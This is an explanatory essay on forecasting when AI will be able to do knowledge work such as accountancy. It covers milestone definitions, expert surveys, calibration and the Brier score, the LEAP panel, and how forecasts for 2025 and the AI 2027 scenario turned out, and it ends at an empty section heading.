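# Forecasting when AI will be able to do knowledge work, and planning a career without a reliable date

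## What an AI timeline forecast predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of performance. AI researchers, forecasting groups and policy institutes publish timelines, and people making career decisions read them. For example, someone might be deciding at the end of 2026 whether to take a professional course in accountancy that runs from 2027 to 2029. The course costs fees and two years of lower earnings, and it pays off only if employers keep hiring newly qualified accountants for a good while afterwards. A headline such as "human-level AI by 2030" usually doesn't settle the decision, because it leaves out what the AI could do by then and how sure the forecaster was.

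### Knowledge work and capability milestones

Knowledge work is work that consists mainly of handling information. Accountancy is an example: according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, an accountant's duties include examining financial statements, preparing tax returns and suggesting to management how to cut costs. The category has no clear boundary, so anyone who wants to measure it has to choose one. OpenAI's researchers did so for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covering 44 occupations. They took each occupation's task list from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and had a language model sort the tasks into digital and non-digital. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, so up to 40% of the tasks in a "digital" job can be non-digital.

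A capability milestone is a stated level of performance that an AI system either has or has not reached. "AI can do accountancy" is too vague to be one, since two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it had reached that level. A timeline gives estimated dates for reaching a milestone, preferably as a probability for each of several years.

The stated level matters a great deal, as accountancy shows. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams in 2023. They gave nine leading models of mid-2026 160 tasks from the month-end close, the routine in which a company reconciles its accounts and brings its books up to date. Accounting experts built ten fictional companies with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, and wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task.

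The best model met 56.4% of the criteria. Getting a whole task right was much harder: with eight attempts at each task, the top model produced at least one fully correct answer on 21.5% of them. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right on all eight attempts. Someone who predicted a few years ago that AI would "do accountancy by 2026" was therefore right if the milestone was the exams, and badly wrong if it was closing the books reliably. (These scores belong to July 2026 and will date quickly.)

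### Capability, deployment and social change

Even a precise milestone concerns only what a system can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages that forecasts often run together:

- **Capability existence:** some system can do the work, probably while it is still inside the company that developed it.
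- **Operational deployment:** products and workflows in wide use include the capability, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on such things as productivity and labour markets.

Accountancy has reached a different point on each. The month-end results show partial capability. Deployment has begun. Benchek and colleagues cite a survey of 277 accountants in which AI improved the quality of their work, and Ramp, the company that helped build the benchmark, has its own accounting agent.

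The official projection in O\*NET's *National Employment Trends* shows the number of US accountants and auditors rising about 5%, from 1,579,800 in 2024 to 1,652,600 in 2034, with 124,200 openings a year. Only about 7,300 of those openings come from growth. The rest come from replacing people who leave, so the applicant's prospects depend mostly on whether firms keep replacing leavers. The projection is weak evidence about whether firms will do so, because it is itself a forecast from a 2024 baseline.

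Two forecasts that seem to conflict may both come true, because the stages can be years apart. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Precedents for the length of the gap range from decades for factory electrification to two months for ChatGPT's first 100 million users. The applicant cares most about hiring from 2029 onwards, which depends on deployment, so a capability forecast is useful to them mainly as an early warning.

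### The main targets

Three targets matter most for knowledge work. Two come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

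The third target, called AGI, comes from a panel of AI experts and practised forecasters whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition is much more specific than most uses of the term. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation.

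| Target | What machines must be able to do | Permitted cost | Physical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better than human workers | Below the cost of human workers | Included |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below the cost of human workers | Included |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour | Excluded |

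AGI and HLMI differ in the cost column. A system that outperforms a good accountant at four times the price would pass the AGI test, but most firms would still have a reason to employ the accountant. That reason disappears under HLMI, because the machine must also cost less than the worker.

The survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116, even though these two targets look almost equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know why. One of their suggestions is that some respondents took "full automation" to require adoption, contrary to the instruction. That seems plausible, given that RAND's summary also mistakenly describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

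Forecasts can also use the same abbreviation for different targets. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, without mentioning cost. The median forecast among that project's participants was 2030. That date and the survey's 2047 are forecasts of different targets by different people.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their milestone requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is, if anything, harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Yet the institute's median expert gave only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming AGI arrives this century. Some of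 the difference may be timing, because the institute closed its survey in May, and Lifland and colleagues were reacting to a later estimate that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. But I would not expect six months of news to explain most of the gap.

 Forecasters who look at similar evidence also weigh it differently.

### Reading a distribution over years

A careful forecast gives a range of years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. The quartiles are the years by which that probability reaches 25% and 75%, so the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone arrives between them.

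The Forecasting Research Institute's figures need one more step, because they come in two parts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the quartiles are 2039 and 2065 and the median is 2050. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the two parts:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
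- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

This is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it puts the overall probability above 50% only in the later 2050s, whereas the institute's own heading gives 2050 as the median. The figures imply a less than 20% chance that the milestone arrives before the applicant qualifies in 2029, though the three published points don't show how much less. The figures also imply a substantial chance that it arrives in the middle of the applicant's working life.

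Merging many forecasts into one curve hides a second kind of spread, the disagreement between forecasters. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and combined the task and occupation questions. The resulting curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Yet a quarter of the experts put the probability for 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the curve and the range of expert opinion, rather than only the median year. Readers also need more than the median year, because it doesn't show whether a forecaster is nearly certain or has very little idea.

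### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster's probabilities are more trustworthy if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

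The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose that the first of two events happens and the second does not. Forecaster A gave them 80% and 30%, while forecaster B said 50% to both:

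A: [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

B: [(0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25

Saying 50% to everything always earns 0.25, which makes that figure a handy mark to beat.

A timeline forecast gives a probability that a milestone will arrive by the end of each year it covers, so checking can begin well before 2047. But the first few years provide little evidence about who forecasts well. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it 10% has a squared error of 0.01, and one who gave it 1% has a squared error of 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, even though the forecasts differed by a factor of ten. It takes many resolved questions to tell which forecaster is better, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They add that good calibration on short-term questions does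 not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Under risk, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. For example, an insurer who sells life cover to 40-year-olds does not know which customers will die next year, but does know fairly precisely what share will. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would give them.

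AI timelines fit the second description in both respects. Experts in the same survey gave probabilities from under 1% to over 60% for the same year. The models are unsettled too. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months before their November update, even the most aggressive version of their model put the probability of the AI-driven speed-up they now infer at under 4%.

A probability is still useful under deep uncertainty, but it rests on someone's judgement rather than on data like an insurer's tables, so the applicant's decision can depend on whose forecast they use. Suppose the course returns twice its cost if accountancy jobs last long enough, and nothing if they don't. It breaks even if the chance of the jobs disappearing too soon is 50%. If forecasters were as divided about those jobs as the surveyed experts were about automation by 2048, a quarter of them would put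 that chance below 1%, making the course clearly worth taking, while another quarter would put it above 60%, meaning the course would lose money on average.

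## Surveys of experts

The simplest way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone is to ask people who work on AI. Their estimates deserve extra weight only if working in the field helps someone predict its progress, and researchers have tried to check whether it does.

### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database that reaches back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. They then compared 62 predictions they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert. Because the two groups showed almost the same pattern, with 34% of expert and 39% of non-expert predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years away, they concluded that experts added nothing detectable.

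This fits earlier research on expertise, which found that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no feedback in time to improve.

But the comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An AI researcher who backed a date with a model of hardware trends therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

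Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Researchers working specifically on AGI placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AGI researchers also gave earlier dates in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version from the research group where Grace works. Among predictions since 2000, their median date was 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers, though one group had only 13 people and the other 16.

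Forecasters with different expertise predict different dates, but nobody can yet say whose dates are better. The 18-year gap may exist only because people who expect AGI soon are keener to work on it. The disagreement that Armstrong and Sotala found remains after the correction, since predictions 50 years apart are common in the data.

The cleaned data also show that people who volunteered a prediction in public tended to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered a survey. This is a reason to prefer surveys to headlines, since people with startling views may be more likely to announce them.

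### From small polls to large surveys

Early surveys had small, unrepresentative samples. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that 170 of 549 people answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom called this HLMI, but their definition is less demanding than the "every task" definition that later surveys gave the same term. Of the respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, which probably made the median date earlier. The mean answer was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

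Grace and colleagues dealt with the sampling problem by writing to everyone they could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people replied. Alexander's essay on how the earlier forecasts turned out, *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives the response rates for 2016 and 2022.

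| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

With a 15% response rate, the results could be badly biased if the people who replied think differently from those who did not. The organisers tried to limit this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up details of people who had not replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and in the 2023 results they expected HLMI 11 years sooner. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

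Each date in the table is the year in which the average of all respondents' forecasts reached a 50% probability, not a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs before averaging the curves. The average curve for HLMI reached 10% much sooner, in 2027.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those fourteen months. Each survey drew mostly new respondents, so the results can show very few individuals changing their minds. But the shift is probably not just a change of sample, since researchers from the four venues added in 2023 held similar views to those from the original two. Researchers seem instead to have been reacting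 to a surprising year, and another one could move the date just as far.

Between 2016 and 2022, the full-automation date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date stayed about the same. After 2022, the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier. It is hard to think of news that would have delayed full automation by 28 years without also delaying HLMI.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, treat the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2047 forecast is therefore based on what researchers thought three years ago.

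### How the wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues asked every timing question in two formats. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with settled beliefs would produce the same forecast in either format. In 2023, however, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (about 2040), while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away (about 2057). Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047.

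The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is far bigger, at 69 years. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to, but the two questions were also asked differently. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about full automation first had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

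The list of occupations seems the more likely cause. "Every task" is abstract, and respondents can easily give it a round number. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate has implicitly set an earliest date for automating all jobs. The disruption clause seems too weak to explain the 69-year gap by itself, because respondents would have to think a collapse of science very likely. As far as the published results show, nobody has tested either explanation by swapping the lead-in questions.

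Another question in the survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, compared with the direct questions' estimates of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The 19-year estimate is only a rough check because it ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time.

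Alexander has a simpler explanation for all these effects. Many respondents build computer-vision programs or industrial robots and may never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms. They make up an answer on the spot, and small cues change it. If that is right, the accountancy applicant should not treat either 2047 or 2116 as the field's considered view.

### How the dated tasks fared

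Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. For many of these tasks, the predicted date has passed or AI succeeded early, so we can check the forecasts.

In 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 respondents' forecasts for the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 survey. The respondents did well. They predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and their forecast for the history essay was exactly right. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human Angry Birds players by then, and it had not.

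The 2022 respondents did much worse, even though they had six more years of evidence. Nine tasks arrived earlier than they predicted. None arrived later, but none could be late yet, because respondents had given no task a date before 2024. More seriously, eight of the nine arrived when respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance that they would have. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect at most about three such surprises among 32 tasks. These mistakes were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five tasks, but respondents had put those five between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

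Some of the mistakes were predictions of things AI had already done. The 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and the judges counted this as meeting the milestone.

Alexander suggests that people think in years from now rather than in dates, so a moderately hard task seems five to ten years away whenever they are asked. If respondents had always given the same number of years, their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and keeping the same dates. On this account, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because the number of years they usually give happened to match the pace of progress over the next few years.

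The most distant dates were for mathematics. In 2023, respondents estimated that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years and solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. Armstrong and Sotala had used one of those prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when an insight will come.

Respondents also named occupations likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

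Respondents erred in both directions. The 2016 respondents expected laundry-folding robots by about 2021, and Alexander still counted the task as undone in 2023. But the tasks that AI managed sooner than the 2022 respondents expected mostly involved language and code: answering open-ended questions, writing essays, and producing simple programs. Those are closer to an accountant's work than laundry is, so the applicant has some reason to think that survey dates for knowledge work tend to be too late.

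### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts surveys. It started in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations. It also includes 60 superforecasters (generalist forecasters selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three waves, the four groups of experts gave much the same answers.

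Asking the same people again shows whether individuals are changing their minds. Forecasting Research Institute staff asked experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

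The AGI forecast already described comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but their median date if it does was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance three years earlier.

Both 40% figures come from multiplying two medians. That is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. Three imaginary forecasters show how much this can matter:

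| Forecaster | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **24%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 24%. With different numbers, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. The exact method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses.

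The panel's near-term forecasts have been easier to check. Wave 8 included a question about AI time horizons, which the evaluation group METR estimates for software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert needs. When the wave opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

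The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar result from an earlier wave of the panel. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the forecast for 2030 already looked much too cautious.

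The panel expected progress in mathematics sooner than respondents to the 2023 survey had. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, whereas the survey's respondents had forecast a solution in about 2050. Some of the difference may be because helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it. The panel's experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

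### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

One early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that these predicted vote shares are not the probabilities of the scenarios. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

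The difference could be large. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to do so if it is not. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected vote share is:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) ≈ 36%

If an expert with the same view of the panel predicted a 23% vote share, that expert would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a reader cannot convert the published figure into a probability without knowing what each expert thought of the panel.

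It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The descriptions were more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Anyone who gave their own probability would have supplied the figure the institute originally reported by mistake.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives researchers something definite to score. The institute also noted that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, since this was one question out of 18, but it was also one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so readers were especially likely to quote it. titotal recommended asking for a direct probability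 as well as a prediction that researchers can score, which would have solved most of the problem.

A commenter on titotal's post objected that even the "slow" progress scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less than that had no lower option, and the choice of scenarios may have nudged others towards predicting faster progress.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids the vote-share problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. But the outcome still depends on the panel's judgement, so an expert who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than the one on which they expect AGI to arrive.

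### How much weight to give a survey date

AI Impacts defends expert surveys by arguing that people have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than an unstated assumption. Averaging helps when individual errors point in different directions, but not when everyone shares the same error. If a question format pushes answers 17 years later, or most people habitually place hard problems about ten years off, a larger sample will reproduce the same mistake more precisely. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the one before, which made its estimate of the average opinion more precise, but individual forecasts remained as scattered as before.

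It is also hard to tell whose long-range dates are best from how well they predict the short term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups forecast progress in 2025 about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

For the accountancy applicant, a survey is therefore most useful as a check on overconfidence. A plan that works only if accountants are safe until 2047 conflicts with the views of many experts, as does one that works only if the profession is gone by 2030. The surveys give no good reason to prefer either date, but the record since 2022 is a reason to take the earlier one more seriously than the published medians suggest.

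## Forecasts checked against what happened

Most survey dates are decades away, but forecasters have also made numerical forecasts for the next one to three years, and many of those can now be checked. If nearly all of them erred in the same direction, readers could adjust the longer-range dates accordingly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that they did. He judges that, over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Checks of forecasts on other questions and for other years give more mixed results.

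### The 2022 tournament

The broadest test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It rewarded 169 superforecasters and specialists for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 172 questions were about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

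Four of those answers were AI results that most participants had thought unlikely. The institute's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
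| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

A 10% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but four such misses look much worse. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 of getting all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But general improvements in language models raised all three benchmark scores and led to the olympiad result, so the four results were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

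The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but perhaps not because the experts knew more. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

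Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

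The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't show that trend lines forecast AI better than people do, and a no-change rule would have failed badly on the four AI results. Their success does suggest asking anyone whose forecast departs from a steady trend what they know that the trend leaves out.

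### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year in AI. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey and recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. This group seemed more likely than most to overestimate progress.

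Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
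| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, so later respondents had a much smaller increase to predict.

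Even so, the benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking. Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suggests that some hadn't extended the existing trend, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test.

The respondents did much worse on revenue. Many expected the companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's income multiplied by twelve) to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey's starting figure was out of date because the OpenAI part came from August 2024, but a current figure wouldn't have made these forecasts accurate. Combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

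The survey also included questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these median forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each question, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

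Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third of the survey's 421 forecasters, made much the same mistakes. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. Her overestimates of AI capabilities count against the view that everyone underestimates AI.

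### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. It includes many numbers so that readers could check it as events unfolded.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the story, graded it the following February. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the story. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the story would take about 18 months.

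Some measures were much further behind than others. In the story, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's valuation was $500 billion in October, a level it reached in June in the story.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the graders averaged by category to keep computing power from dominating the result. That gives 58–66%, whereas the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier assessment by a different grader, was more favorable. It put events only about a month behind the story at the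 end of September 2025, six months after publication, which is roughly 83% of the predicted pace.

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures were included. Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow.

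The story's less numerical predictions also had a mixed record. The graders thought the early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter did not, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the story described. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which barely changed on a survey measure.

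When the story was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so a slower pace than the story's isn't quite a failed forecast. Those medians moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI coders that a leading company would value above its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in three months.

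In November 2026 the comparison with the story partly reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the story. They relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, a reader who had relied on the 65% figure in February would have expected the gap to keep growing.

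### Forecasts for 2026

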